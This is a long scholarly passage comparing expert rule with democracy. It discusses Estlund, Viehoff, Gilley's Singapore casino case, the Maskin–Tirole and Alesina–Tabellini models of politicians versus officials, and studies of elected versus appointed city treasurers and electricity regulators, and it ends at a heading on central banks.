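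If a merely possible bias is enough to reject an arrangement, it seems to be enough to reject ordinary elections too, in which older and richer people are more likely to vote. Mulligan argues more broadly that Estlund's objections would rule out democracy and every other plausible system.

Estlund makes a modest case for democracy by comparing it to a jury trial. People should generally respect a jury's verdict even when it is wrong, because a trial is fair and much better than a coin toss at finding the guilty. He thinks democratic laws bind people for similar reasons. Giving everyone an equal vote also avoids the need to rank citizens. But a person could doubt that elections do better than a coin toss without being crazy or vicious. Whether that doubt counts depends on which objections qualify as reasonable, and Estlund leaves that mostly undefined.

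Brennan accepts that experts have no special right to rule. In a passage from his book, posted on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he says that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but may not force him to eat it. He bases his argument on something closer to an "anti-authority" principle, that incompetent people should not have power over others. As Landa and Pevnick report, he concedes that restricting the vote is unjust, because reasonable people would disagree about who is competent. He thinks this is no worse than setting a minimum voting age, and less unjust than letting incompetent voters rule.

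This changes who has to justify their power, but only for a while. Once people who fail the test lose their votes, they can still ask why those who passed should rule them, and somebody has to write the test. The comparison with a jury is also imperfect, because a large group can sometimes judge better than its typical member, as Condorcet showed. Evidence that many voters are ignorant therefore does not by itself show that the electorate decides incompetently.

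### Obeying experts nobody can agree on

Viehoff rejects expert rule without having to say whose objections are reasonable. He asks what a person would gain by obeying an expert. Suppose someone has a heart attack on a flight, and a doctor who cannot resuscitate her himself tells you how to do it. You ought to follow his orders because you ought to help her anyway and, since you don't know how, obeying him is the best way to do it.

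You benefit only if you can tell who the expert is. Suppose you answer some set of moral questions correctly 60% of the time, a real expert 80% and a plausible fraud 40%. If the probability that you pick the real expert is q, then by obeying your pick you will be right with probability

0.8q + 0.4(1 − q)

This is better than 60% only if q is more than 50%. Viehoff sets a higher standard by requiring people to be better at identifying the expert than at answering the questions themselves. He would be correct if frauds were always wrong, and q would then have to exceed 75%. But frauds are sometimes right, so he somewhat overstates the difficulty.

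It is still hard to identify experts on moral questions. You can judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit, even if you can't make shoes yourself, but you can judge a moral adviser's record only by comparing it with your own considered opinions. Someone who thinks abortion is murder and someone who thinks it is a right will therefore trust different advisers. They might agree that a particular person is honest and unbiased, but thousands of other people are too, so those qualities don't single anyone out. A government needs authority over nearly everyone in a country, which no single expert would have.

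Citizens could instead obey whoever has some visible mark of wisdom, such as the top score in an exam, much as small children obey their parents without knowing why they should. Viehoff expects this to fail in politics because ambitious people would learn to get the mark without being wise, and citizens who did not know why they were obeying would be slow to notice.

Viehoff admits that the argument depends on how much people disagree, so it is weaker on technical matters. He allows that if a democracy has given its citizens a duty to limit the spread of a disease, they may have to obey the government's chief scientist about how to do it.

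Viehoff's argument also applies only to obeying people *because* they are experts. A central banker's power comes from a law, and people can benefit from having a competent central banker even if they don't know who is competent. Viehoff therefore thinks voters and constitution-writers may consider competence when they fill or design offices. He denies that experts are entitled to office, since the fastest runner may deserve a prize without deserving any particular one. His argument is a good one against philosopher-kings, but it doesn't rule out a parliament delegating decisions to experts.

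### Who chooses the destination

Michael Walzer replied to Plato that a navigator doesn't choose the destination. This would not have persuaded Plato, whose philosopher knows what is good and so would also know which ports are worth visiting. Walzer's reply therefore also needs Estlund's point that knowing what is best does not give someone the right to decide. Even if the navigator correctly believes that everyone would be happier in Corfu, passengers who chose Crete may still insist on going there.

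The philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed a similar division of labour for a whole government, in which citizens choose society's aims, and officials and experts find the means. Voters would then need to know much less. They could decide, for example, that taxes should do as much as possible for the poorest people, without knowing which taxes would do that.

The division works well when people care only about the cost and effectiveness of the means. Few passengers mind which sail the crew hoists. But passengers who chose to go to Crete haven't agreed to let the crew throw one family's belongings overboard, even if the quickest way there requires it.

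In a political example from Landa and Pevnick, citizens tell their legislators to minimise the loss of innocent life, and the legislators respond by banning both private handguns and abortion. Many citizens would be furious, because they regard owning a gun or controlling their own reproduction as important in itself.

A defender of the division could say that citizens should count such things among their aims, for example by asking for fewer deaths without a ban on handguns. That would work for conflicts they can foresee, but Landa and Pevnick argue that ranking every aim in advance would be about as demanding as making policy. It seems more practical for experts to come back to elected representatives whenever a proposed means turns out to matter to people. Representatives would then have to keep making decisions after setting the aims, as Pitkin expected.

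Landa and Pevnick also doubt that citizens could tell whether officials had done as they were told. If voters ask for a smaller racial wealth gap and the gap shrinks a little, they cannot easily know whether officials could have shrunk it further. A published numerical target makes it easier to check whether officials did what voters asked, but many aims have no such target.

### Elections as a way of giving power to the competent

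Landa and Pevnick think that people who see a choice between democracy and epistocracy have overlooked a way of having both, which is to elect representatives. Representatives are a small group with much more power than other citizens and a lot of freedom between elections. In a well-designed system, they should also be more competent than the people who elect them.

Holding office gives people a reason to learn. A member of a parliament of 500 is far more likely to affect the result of a vote than one citizen among millions, so she has more reason to study the question. She can also lose her seat if voters dislike the results. Landa and Pevnick expect these incentives to improve the decisions of almost any reasonably able person.

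The second is that voters can choose capable candidates and remove poor ones. They do not need to know which policy would revive the economy, only to notice that it is doing badly, which is much easier. Over many elections, the worst representatives should tend to lose their seats.

Neither process requires citizens to agree in advance on who is wise, and anyone may stand. If a group with a harmful bias gets into office, voters can replace it once they see the results. Holding an intelligence test every four years and giving votes to the top tenth would also change who holds power, but people would still have to accept the test.

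Landa and Pevnick describe what elections could do under good rules, and they acknowledge that many democracies fall well short of this. Fame and money help candidates win. Politicians may also pander to voters who see politicians' actions but misunderstand what those actions will achieve.

The word "epistocracy" fits only part of their account. If almost anyone would become competent in office, competence comes from having power and is not the reason for giving it. Only choosing better candidates resembles what Plato wanted, and even then the winners have power because people voted for them. Estlund could probably accept most of this. In *Democracy Counts*, he agrees that representatives are rulers with powers other citizens lack, and he regards representation as democratic if citizens can take those powers back (Estlund 2012).

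In *Political Representation and Lay Expertise*, Bodini (2024) objects to the idea that representation exists to put an expert elite in charge. People without credentials have "lay expertise". Tenants, for example, know which flats flood and which landlords ignore complaints. Bodini thinks representatives should combine such knowledge with that of specialists. Someone who accepts this can still want competent representatives, but would look for more than specialist knowledge in them. A parliament made up entirely of economists would lack much of the knowledge it needed.

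### Singapore's casinos

Gilley's main example is a decision that pleased experts more than it pleased the public. In 1970 Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, refused to allow a casino because he thought it would corrupt the country's morals. In 2004 the government, now led by his son Lee Hsien Loong, began to reconsider. At a public forum late that year, 52% of people opposed casinos on any grounds and another 30% opposed them unless there were strong safeguards. The government announced in 2005 that it would go ahead, and the casinos opened in 2010.

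The government did adopt safeguards. Residents pay S$100 (about $70) a day to enter, and by March 2016 it had banned 48,000 people who were bankrupt or received certain kinds of public aid. Even if these safeguards had satisfied everyone in the 30%, a narrow majority of those at the forum would still have been opposed, though people who go to a forum about casinos may not be typical. In a 2013 survey, only a quarter of respondents opposed the casinos on any grounds. Experience may have reassured people, or they may have got used to casinos they could not stop.

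Gilley then makes a rough estimate of whether the casinos were worth having. A conservative forecast was that they would add half a percentage point to annual economic growth, which he converts into about $1.5 billion of extra output in 2015. Singapore had about 27,000 problem gamblers. He assumes that the casinos caused every case, which exaggerates the harm, and divides one figure by the other:

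$1.5 billion ÷ 27,000 ≈ $55,000 per problem gambler per year

The casinos would therefore be a mistake only if each problem gambler cost society more than about $55,000 a year in lost work, extra child care and so on. Published estimates for similar economies run from about $1,000 to $10,000. At $10,000 each, the total cost would be $270 million, less than a fifth of the benefit. In 2016 casino revenues were on course to be 30% below their 2014 peak, but even if the benefit fell by 30%, the break-even cost per gambler would be almost $39,000 a year.

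The sum is robust for what it counts, but it leaves out several things. The extra output includes the profits of foreign owners, so it is not the same as the gain to Singaporeans. The land and money could also have produced something else. Gilley mentions this but keeps the full $1.5 billion because the casinos earn three quarters of the resorts' revenue. That shows that resorts without casinos would have earned less, but not that the whole $1.5 billion was a net gain. The total also does not show who gains and who loses, and shareholders' dividends do not compensate families that have lost their savings.

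The calculation's largest omission is the objection that Lee Kuan Yew made in 1970. It gives no weight to the view that a government should not make money from addiction. With costs at the top of the range, the casinos' benefits exceed their costs by about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly $220 for each of Singapore's 5.5 million inhabitants. An economist could ask opponents whether avoiding casinos is worth that much to them. Some would give a figure, but others would say that the question misses the point, because their objection is about what a government may do.

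Gilley concludes that the decision was just by the technocratic test and unjust by the democratic one. He treats the two tests as separate spheres, adapting Walzer's principle that having one good thing, such as expertise, should not by itself bring another, such as power. On this view, being right does not by itself entitle experts to overrule citizens, and a majority should not take over technical work merely because of its numbers.

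Gilley illustrates the second danger with South Africa, where about 35% of households still cooked and heated with fuels such as coal, wood and paraffin, which killed 2,500 or more people a year. In 1998 officials proposed a policy to make these fuels safer. Politicians refused to pay for it because the fuels reminded people of apartheid, when only white people had electricity. This is a good example of elected politicians ignoring facts that mattered to their own voters. But Gilley also praises the apartheid state as technocratic in many ways, and its distribution of electricity suggests that a skilled government can neglect most of its people when it answers only to a minority.

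Gilley suggests leaning towards experts when a question is complex and towards democracy when it involves many conflicting values. This favours experts for central banking and citizens for redeveloping a city. He admits that the casino question was both highly complex and full of conflicting values, so his rule does not settle his main example, and the same is probably true of most hard cases.

The spheres seem better treated as two tests that any decision can pass or fail than as two separate sets of decisions. Someone still has to decide which test matters more in a given case, and that is a value question. Singapore's prime minister answered it when he told parliament that the casino was "a policy matter" and did not deserve a referendum. An elected leader may make that decision, but voters who disagree need a real chance to remove him, and Gilley does not think Singapore's elections are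 free and fair enough to give them one.

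## Two economic models of who should decide

Decision-makers choose differently when voters can remove them. Two pairs of economists have modelled this effect. They compare what each kind of decision-maker stands to gain and favour whichever is most likely to decide well. The kind of question therefore matters only because it affects these incentives.

### Direct votes, politicians and judges

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, compare decisions made by direct public vote, by a politician who then faces re-election, and by a "judge" who stays in office whatever voters think. Most of their conclusions about judges also apply to appointed officials with secure jobs.

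The model has two periods, each with a choice between two options. The right option is the one voters would prefer if they knew all the facts. Without those facts, they think option A is right with probability p, which is at least one half, so A is the popular option.

In this model, officials know which option is right but may not want it. An official shares the public's interests with probability s, which is more than one half. Otherwise she prefers the wrong option, perhaps because it helps an industry she favours. Voters cannot tell which sort of official they have. In the basic version, they also don't learn before the election whether her first decision was right, so they can judge her only by what she chose.

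Officials want to leave a legacy and to hold office. An official values making her preferred choice at G and a period in office at R. In the second period she faces no further election, so she does as she likes. Staying in office is therefore worth d × (G + R) to her in the first period, where d is less than 1 if she cares less about the future than the present. If that is more than G, she will give up her preferred choice to keep her job. For example, if G is 10, R is 5 and d is 0.8, staying in office is worth 12, which is more than 10, so she gives up her preferred choice.

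*Pandering* means choosing the popular option to win re-election, whatever one believes to be right. In this model, even an official who wants the best for the public will pander if she values holding office enough.

### Counting correct decisions

Suppose that the public is right with probability 0.6 and that an official shares its interests with probability 0.7. Each arrangement then produces an expected number of correct decisions out of two:

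- In a direct vote the public picks A both times, which gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.
- A judge always does what she prefers, which gives 2 × 0.7 = 1.4.
- A politician who panders picks A in the first period and what she prefers in the second, which gives 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3.
- A politician who doesn't pander gives about 1.44.

The last figure is higher than the judge's because voters learn about an official from her first decision. An official who isn't pandering picks A either because she shares the public's interests and A is right (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) or because she doesn't and B is right (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). An official who picks A therefore has a 78% chance of sharing the public's interests (0.42 ÷ 0.54), compared with 61% for one who picks B. A newcomer has a 70% chance, so voters keep officials who picked A and replace those who picked B.

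The second decision is then right with probability 0.42 + 0.46 × 0.7 = 0.742, and adding the 0.7 from the first period gives 1.442. In general the total is

s × [1 + s + 2p(1 − s)]

The voters' reasoning is sound, but it creates pressure to pander. Once officials know that picking A improves their chances, those who care most about office all pick A, and voters no longer learn anything from the choice. The panderer's 1.3 is halfway between the figures for the direct vote and the judge, so an arrangement that leads to pandering can never be the best of the three.

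Both probabilities are above one half, as the paper assumes. However, a government can't choose between totals of 1.3 and 1.44, because the result depends on how much its politicians value office. The totals also treat both decisions as equally important.

The ranking changes as the public becomes better informed:

| Chance that the public is right | Direct vote | Judge | Politician who panders | Politician who does not |
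|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| 0.72 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.53 |

If the public is only guessing, its view of the first decision doesn't help it identify good officials, and elections add nothing. Once the public is right slightly more than 75% of the time, direct votes do better than even a politician who doesn't pander. Just below that point, the best system is a mixture in which voters who dismiss a politician hold a referendum instead of electing a successor. When the public is right 72% of the time, the total under this system is 1.50.

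Maskin and Tirole expect the public to be right more often on familiar questions than on technical ones, and they count questions largely about basic values as familiar.

Elected officials should also have more freedom than judges to depart from established policy. If the status quo were known to be right 71% of the time, it would be better to require a judge to follow it but let a politician who doesn't pander choose freely, because her choices help voters decide whether to keep her.

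### Why well-meaning officials pander

Gersen and Stephenson's *Over-Accountability* (2014) gives an example in which the official answers to a president. The American transport secretary must decide whether to require rear-facing cameras in new cars. The probability that the cameras are worth their cost is one half, and only the secretary knows whether they are. She is equally likely to be public-spirited or loyal to the car industry, and if she is loyal to the industry, she never requires cameras.

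If a public-spirited secretary always did the right thing, the decision would be right 75% of the time. But if she decided against cameras, the president would think there was a two-thirds chance that she was working for the industry, whereas requiring them would prove that she wasn't. A public-spirited secretary who cares enough about keeping her job will therefore require cameras even when she knows they are a waste of money, and the decision will be right only half the time.

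Appointing officials therefore doesn't prevent pandering if a president can dismiss them at will, as he now can members of the Federal Trade Commission.

Officials may also pander to hide poor judgement. *Dynamic Incentives and the Optimal Delegation of Political Power* (Eggertsson and Le Borgne, 2005) assumes that everyone wants the same policies, but some people are better at predicting what will work. A politician who privately doubts a popular war may still vote for it, because she would look foolish if she opposed it and it succeeded. If she supports it and it fails, she has made the same mistake as everyone else.

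### When voters find out in time

Pandering becomes less attractive if voters may learn before the election whether the decision was right. If the official who values her choice at 10 and staying in office at 12 shares the public's interests, Maskin and Tirole's conditions imply that a chance of just over 1 in 12 that voters will find out is enough to stop her pandering. Some officials who don't share those interests will still pick A when it is right for the public. If voters find out more than about 83% of the time, all officials who don't share the public's interests make the right first decision, and the expected total rises to 1.7.

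The case for elected decision-makers is therefore much stronger where results appear quickly. Voters can judge a mayor's new bus timetable within a week, but a minister who changes how schools teach reading may be out of office before anyone can measure the effect. Independent auditors can help by telling voters sooner how well a policy is working. Maskin and Tirole suggest that auditors shouldn't face election themselves, because they might then pander to voters too.

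So far officials have known the right answer without effort. Suppose instead that finding it lowers an official's payoff by 3, that making her preferred choice raises it by 10, and that the public is right with probability 0.6. If she doesn't investigate, she can pick A, the public's choice, and be right 60% of the time. Investigating raises this to 100%, which adds 4 to her expected payoff. That is more than the 3 she loses by investigating, so a judge will do it.

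A politician also has to consider that 40% of the time she will discover that B is right, and will lose office if she acts on it. If staying in office is worth 4.5 to her, this lowers her average gain from investigating by 1.8, to 2.2. That is less than the cost of investigating, so she remains ignorant and picks A. This is Maskin and Tirole's main reason for giving highly technical decisions to officials who don't face election.

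The importance of a decision has the opposite effect. An official deciding whether to go to war may care more about her place in history than about the next election, so she is less likely to pander. Maskin and Tirole would therefore give such decisions to a politician rather than a judge, because voters can use what they learn to replace the politician, even though she decides no better than the judge would.

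### When the majority should not get its way

In the basic model, the public has a single interest. Maskin and Tirole add minorities in a separate version, in which the majority knows that A is best for them and the minority knows that B is best for them. Suppose most of a town wants a ring road that would pass through one small district. With probability x, the road is only a nuisance to the district and the town as a whole gains 1. Otherwise, it ruins the district and the town as a whole loses 3. Not building it counts as 0.

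Let 40% of officials always side with the majority, 20% always side with the minority, and 40% do what is best overall. If nobody panders and the town makes two such decisions, the expected net gains are:

| Chance that the majority should prevail | Direct votes | Judge | Politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.20 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 0.98 | 1.84 | 1.52 | 1.67 |

In a direct vote, the majority always chooses to build the road, which is fine if building it hardly ever does serious harm. If it often does, the judge is the best choice, because the majority can't remove her for protecting the district. Elected politicians are best when the risk of serious harm is between these extremes. Elections tend to remove officials who always side with the minority, but they also remove some who refused the road for good reason. If politicians pander, even fair-minded ones build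 the first road, and electing them is never the best arrangement.

Maskin and Tirole suggest that the American constitution works roughly like this table. When a decision affects a constitutional right, a minority may be in danger, so the decision passes from elected politicians to appointed judges. The idea is attractive, but someone first has to decide which harms are serious enough to become rights.

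### Looking competent and getting re-elected

Unlike Maskin and Tirole's judge, who acts on her own convictions, the senior official in Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) wants to seem able, because this will help her get a good job later or be remembered well. The paper compares her with a politician who wants to win the next election. Its clearest example of such an official is a central bank governor.

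The result of a policy depends on ability, effort and luck:

y = θ + a + ε

Here y is performance, θ is ability, a is effort and ε is luck. Ability follows a bell curve with average m and variance σθ², and luck follows one with average 0 and variance σε². The decision-maker chooses her effort before she learns her ability, and everyone else sees only her performance.

The official's reward is other people's estimate of her ability. They expect some level of effort, aᵉ, and subtract it from her performance. What remains is a mixture of ability and luck, so they treat only part of any surprise as evidence of ability:

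estimated ability = m + β(y − aᵉ − m), where β = σθ² ÷ (σθ² + σε²)

The politician's reward is the probability of re-election. Voters keep him if he does at least as well as they expect from an average replacement:

reward = probability that y ≥ m + aᵉ

Alesina and Tabellini set the value of a good reputation and the value of office both equal to 1. Each person works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains. For the official, an extra unit of effort raises her estimated ability by β. For the politician, a little extra effort raises the chance of re-election in proportion to the height of the bell curve at its centre. If C′(a) is the cost of a little more effort, their efforts satisfy

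official: C′(a) = β

politician: C′(a) = 1 ÷ √(2π(σθ² + σε²))

where π is the usual 3.14. Nobody is fooled in the end, because observers correctly predict how hard each will work. But neither can afford to do less, since observers would take the poor result as a sign of low ability.

As a numerical example, suppose the cost of effort is a²/2, so that C′(a) = a, and the variance of luck is 1. Suppose also that the variance of ability is 0.25 in a routine task, where people differ little in ability, and 4 in a technical task, where they differ a lot.

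| Task | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Technical | 0.80 | 0.18 |

In the technical task, good results are strong evidence of ability, so the official has more reason to produce them, and any improvement helps her reputation. The politician gains only if his effort lifts his results above the threshold. When ability varies widely, his results will probably be far above or far below it, so a little more work rarely changes whether he meets it.

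The model doesn't assume that the official is more able than the politician, although that is the usual reason for preferring experts. The case for giving officials technical tasks is even stronger if they are more able, or if fellow specialists judge their work, since specialists can distinguish skill from luck better than voters can.

In the model, the official generally works harder as ability varies more, and the politician works less hard. But the official doesn't necessarily work harder than the politician at technical tasks. If office were worth five times as much as a good reputation, the politician's effort would be 1.78 in the routine task and 0.89 in the technical one, higher than the official's in both.

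### Changing preferences and compensation for losers

This result implies that officials should also conduct foreign policy, since people surely differ a lot in their ability to do so. Yet almost every country leaves it to politicians. Alesina and Tabellini explain why in a second part (2008), which considers several tasks at once. Their working paper (2004) sets out the argument at length.

A law has to state an official's mission in advance, but the public may later want something different. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it will want task 1 done and a 30% chance that it will want task 2. The law will assign the official task 1, and she will put all her effort into it. If her effort is 0.8, the public gets an average of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 units of useful effort. A politician who puts in only 0.6, but always on the task the public wants, provides slightly more. Alesina and Tabellini note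 that Americans' foreign policy preferences changed greatly after 11 September 2001. Public agreement on wanting low inflation is much more stable.

Politicians also have a reason to compensate people who lose from a policy. For example, an official whose job is to build a motorway with the greatest total benefit will choose a good route, but has no reason to compensate the people whose homes are in the way. A politician who needs their votes will offer them money or something else they want. The politician puts in less effort than the official, because re-election depends on several things at once, but spreads the gains more evenly.

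The politician has this advantage only if he needs the losers' votes. In Alesina and Tabellini's model of compensation, there are two groups and he has to please both. In their model of dividing a cake, there are three voters, and he gives half the cake to each of two and nothing to the third. He can also keep those two votes while producing a smaller cake. If a challenger would produce 9 slices and nobody knows who would get them, each voter expects 3, so the incumbent can match this for two voters with only 6 slices.

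An official told to divide the cake equally has no such temptation, so voters who don't know which group they will be in should prefer her. But if nobody can define a fair division in advance, her choice may be arbitrary, and cautious voters may prefer the politician, who looks after two people out of three. A local minority in the path of a motorway could be left out like the third voter.

### Short-termism and vested interests

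Short-termism is a reason to delegate to officials. A politician facing an election next year gains little from a policy that costs money now and brings benefits in ten years, because voters may have forgotten by then who was responsible. Officials often serve longer terms, and a failure that comes to light after they leave can still damage their reputation. Eggertsson and Le Borgne add that an official with a long contract has more reason to learn a complicated job, because she will be there to use what she learns. The drawback is that nobody can remove her if she turns out to be incompetent.

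A related problem is that a government may want to break its own promises. If people expect low inflation, a surprise rise in prices can reduce unemployment for a while. A politician whom voters judge on both inflation and unemployment will be tempted to cause such a rise, but people learn to expect this and raise their prices and wages in advance. The country then has higher inflation without lower unemployment. An official whose only mission is low inflation isn't tempted, so people can believe her when she promises to keep inflation low.

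An official can help with short-termism while leaving the decision to elected politicians. If a budget office reveals that the government is hiding a deficit, for example, voters can take this into account at the next election. Maskin and Tirole make a similar argument for auditors.

The case for officials is also stronger where vested interests are strong. Alesina and Tabellini model a decision-maker who can spend effort on the public or on a small organised group. The group can bribe either an official or a politician, but bribery is illegal and risky. It can also legally contribute to a politician's campaign, which helps him win over voters who would otherwise be dissatisfied. If the contributions are effective enough, the politician spends all his effort on the group. An official is therefore safer where courts are strong enough to deter bribery, but loses this advantage where courts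 are weak, because the group can bribe either one.

### What politicians choose to give away

In practice, politicians usually decide what to delegate. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, find that these choices generally differ from what is best for society.

Suppose a politician keeps a task that an official would do better. Replacing him wouldn't help voters, because they expect his opponent to keep it too. In the simplest version of the model, he has an even chance of re-election whatever he delegates. He therefore hands over tasks that are hard work and keeps those that bring him perks.

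The politician always keeps control of redistribution, because it lets him build a coalition that will re-elect him. He is also reluctant to give up policies over which rival industries compete for favours, such as trade, because they attract contributions. The argument about vested interests would give these policies to officials. If only one powerful lobby is involved, he has less reason to hold on to the policy, because the lobby can keep most of the gains.

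Politicians may want to delegate risky tasks so that an official can take the blame when things go wrong. According to Alesina and Tabellini, European politicians publicly blame the European Commission for spending limits that they sometimes welcome in private. But a politician may prefer to keep a risky task, because voters see his performance less clearly than on a safer one, which lets him put in less effort.

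Eggertsson and Le Borgne are more optimistic about the delegation that does happen. In their model it always benefits society, though politicians delegate too little. Their result differs largely because the politicians in their model want the same policies as everyone else. Both models imply that a government's refusal to delegate a task is only weak evidence that delegation would be a mistake.

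### What the models leave out

*Industries can capture officials.* Maskin and Tirole allow for officials who favour an industry, but in their model the industry can't make this more likely. Power that voters can't take away may be especially worth lobbying for. If lobbying reduced the chance that a judge shares the public's interests from 0.7 to 0.6, her expected total would fall from 1.4 to 1.2, below that of a politician who panders.

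In Alesina and Tabellini's model, the official works hard partly to impress future employers. If those employers are companies she regulates, they may value leniency more than skill. Alesina and Tabellini mention this "revolving door" between government and industry in a footnote, but they assume in their main result that employers reward ability. This assumption seems a serious weakness in the argument for giving officials the decisions that matter most to vested interests.

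*People disagree about what counts as good performance.* Both models need a correct option or a measure of success. Suppose a central bank lowers inflation by two points and 100,000 people lose their jobs. Whether the governor did well depends partly on values, so her reputation depends on whose opinion she cares about. In the ring-road example, somebody had to decide that the harm of ruining a district was three times the benefit of a useful road.

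*Having a say may be worth something in itself.* In both models, an arrangement's value depends entirely on its results, so 1.4 correct decisions are better than 1.2 whoever makes them. Neither model includes Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss. Gersen and Stephenson, who work in the same tradition, explicitly set aside independent standards of justice and the difficulty of combining many citizens' preferences into one.

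The models are useful for showing how a particular way of appointing or removing people is likely to distort decisions, but these omissions make them less useful for judging whether a gain in accuracy is worth a loss of control.

### Incentives and Pitkin's scale

Pitkin's scale, which runs from questions an expert can answer to matters of taste, often leads to the same conclusion as the models. The breaking point of a bridge is a technical matter on which engineers can judge one another's work, so both approaches favour the engineer. Setting a pension age requires the government to respond to changing opinions and compensate people who lose out, so Alesina and Tabellini's model favours elected representatives, as does Pitkin's scale.

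Pitkin disagrees with Alesina and Tabellini about who should decide how to share money between the regions of a country. How much richer regions owe to poorer ones is a question of values, so Pitkin would leave it to representatives. Alesina and Tabellini prefer an official if someone can state in advance what a fair division is, because they expect politicians to favour the regions whose votes they need.

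Alesina and Tabellini describe two Indian bodies with similar tasks. The Finance Commission is independent and distributes revenue among the states by set criteria such as relative poverty. The Planning Commission included politicians and members of the government. Alesina and Tabellini cite the economist Stuti Khemani's finding that the Finance Commission's transfers were more consistent with the stated aims of fairness.

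That finding supports the prediction about incentives, but it measures success against aims that somebody had already chosen. An official who decides how much poverty should count compared with population is settling the question that Pitkin would reserve for representatives. Elected members could set those weights themselves and leave officials to apply them. They would still be tempted to favour their own states, but less so if the formula had to last for many years, because few of them could know which states they would need to please by the end.

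## What studies of elected and appointed officials have found

Alesina and Tabellini's model predicts that appointed officials will often do better than elected ones at technical tasks. To test this, researchers need places where both kinds of official do the same job. They also have to account for places choosing how to fill their offices. If richer cities prefer to appoint officials, some of the effects of wealth will look like effects of appointment in a simple comparison.

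### City treasurers in California

Some Californian cities elect the treasurer who manages their debt, and in others the city council appoints one. An elected treasurer usually only has to live in the city and have no criminal conviction, whereas a council can hire a specialist from anywhere. Whalley (2013), in *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers*, estimated that appointing the treasurer cuts a city's cost of borrowing by 19 to 31%. This cost is the interest a city pays in a year divided by the debt it owes, and hardly anyone would dispute that a lower figure is better.

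A study of 352 cities found that those with elected treasurers paid 25% more to borrow, according to Chicago Policy Review's *IOU*. That gap proves little about the effect of electing treasurers, because these cities also tend to have poorer residents and more debt, so lenders may see them as riskier. An earlier draft of the study, Whalley's *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers* (2010), covered 301 cities and addressed this problem in two ways.

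After adjusting for differences in income, education, employment and other factors, he still found that appointed treasurers cut borrowing costs by 17 to 31%. As a check, he repeated the analysis for city clerks, who have nothing to do with debt but are usually appointed in cities that appoint their treasurer. After the same adjustments, appointing the clerk made no statistically significant difference to borrowing costs. This suggests that appointing a treasurer isn't merely a sign of a well-run city.

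Whalley's second method, which economists call *regression discontinuity*, compared cities where referendums on appointing the treasurer narrowly passed with cities where they narrowly failed. Such cities are likely to be similar, and chance may decide which side wins. If borrowing costs then fall only where the referendum passed, the new treasurer is the most likely reason. Whalley found savings of 20 to 29% in borrowing costs. Before the votes, there was no significant gap between the two groups of cities.

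The main weakness is the small number of cases. There were 36 referendums in 31 cities, and only ten passed. Whalley therefore included lopsided votes as well as close ones and adjusted for the share voting yes, so the result depends partly on fitting the right curve to a few points. The saving was no longer statistically significant in one check that left out cities with repeated referendums and adjusted for local characteristics. The similar answers from two such different methods are reassuring.

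Whalley also compared older and newer debt. In cities that switched to appointment, average interest rates were 25 to 29% lower on debt issued before the referendum, but there was no clear difference on newer debt. A new treasurer can change the rate on old debt only by refinancing it, which takes skill and attention to the market. It is when selling new debt that a treasurer could most easily favour banks that had paid for a campaign. The savings therefore seem to come from better work rather than from resistance to lobbying.

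This only partly tests Alesina and Tabellini's prediction, which concerns effort, because appointed treasurers may have worked harder or may just have known more about bonds. Whalley asked cities for their treasurers' educational records, but many had kept too few to be useful.

The typical saving was more than $10 per resident a year, or about $300,000 for a city. Whalley calculated that if all 133 cities with elected treasurers switched to appointing them, they would save about $40 million a year. He found no clear sign that cities passed the savings on to taxpayers, so the money probably went on other services. Elected councils still decided how to use it. Whalley warns against generalising from a task as technical as managing debt.

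Elections can also affect how officials borrow. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, reports that officials who win by narrower margins are more likely to sell bonds through competitive bidding. The effect is larger for elected mayors than for city managers, and when the next election is near. According to the brief, these officials accept higher interest and administrative costs to protect themselves from allegations of impropriety. But Whalley cites research showing that competitive sales are cheaper, so even in public finance it can be hard to tell whether political caution costs money.

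### Electricity regulators

American states regulate what electricity companies may charge, and some elect their regulators while others appoint them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that elected regulators should be more favourable to consumers. Where the governor appoints the regulator, a voter has one vote to cover schools, taxes, crime and electricity. If she likes a candidate's plans for schools, she will probably vote for him even if his choice of regulator would add $60 a year to her bill. The electricity company cares about little except the regulator, so a candidate can win its support by promising a regulator it likes, without losing many voters. When voters elect the regulator separately, electricity is the only issue, and candidates do better by siding with consumers.

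Besley and Coate argue that even well-informed voters may have little influence over electricity prices if they have to settle a dozen other questions with the same vote. Maskin and Tirole's argument, by contrast, depends on how much voters know.

The evidence fits the theory. Besley's overview of the research describes a comparison of 40 states that did not change how they chose regulators between 1960 and 1997. Households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less, in 1992 prices, after adjustments for local costs and population. Using data from 1985, another economist had found that telephone charges were lower in states with elected regulators.

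Price differences between states that never switched may not be due to how they choose regulators, because voters who care a lot about cheap electricity may insist on electing their regulators and might have got cheap electricity anyway. Whalley notes that only three states changed their method in the period, too few to show much about what happens after a switch. Guerriero (2006), in *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, tried to allow for states' reasons for choosing each method, and found that electing the administrative law judges who take part in regulation still affected prices but electing the regulators did not. Whalley describes the wider research on elected and appointed regulators as mixed. The $60 estimate is therefore less secure than the estimate of the treasurers' savings.

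It is also less clear what the $60 measures. It could be money that companies would otherwise have taken as excess profit, in which case consumers gain and little is lost. But if elected regulators hold prices below the cost of replacing old power lines, customers will later face blackouts or a sudden rise in bills. An appointed regulator may let a company charge for power stations that nobody needs. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from annual prices alone. They would also need records of investment and power cuts, probably over several decades.

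Even complete records might not show which kind of regulator decides better. Researchers can find out which produces cheaper or more reliable electricity, but if one is cheaper and the other more reliable, people will disagree about which is better. A family struggling with its bills might accept an extra power cut each year to save $60, but someone who depends on a ventilator at home would not.

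### Central bank laws and inflation

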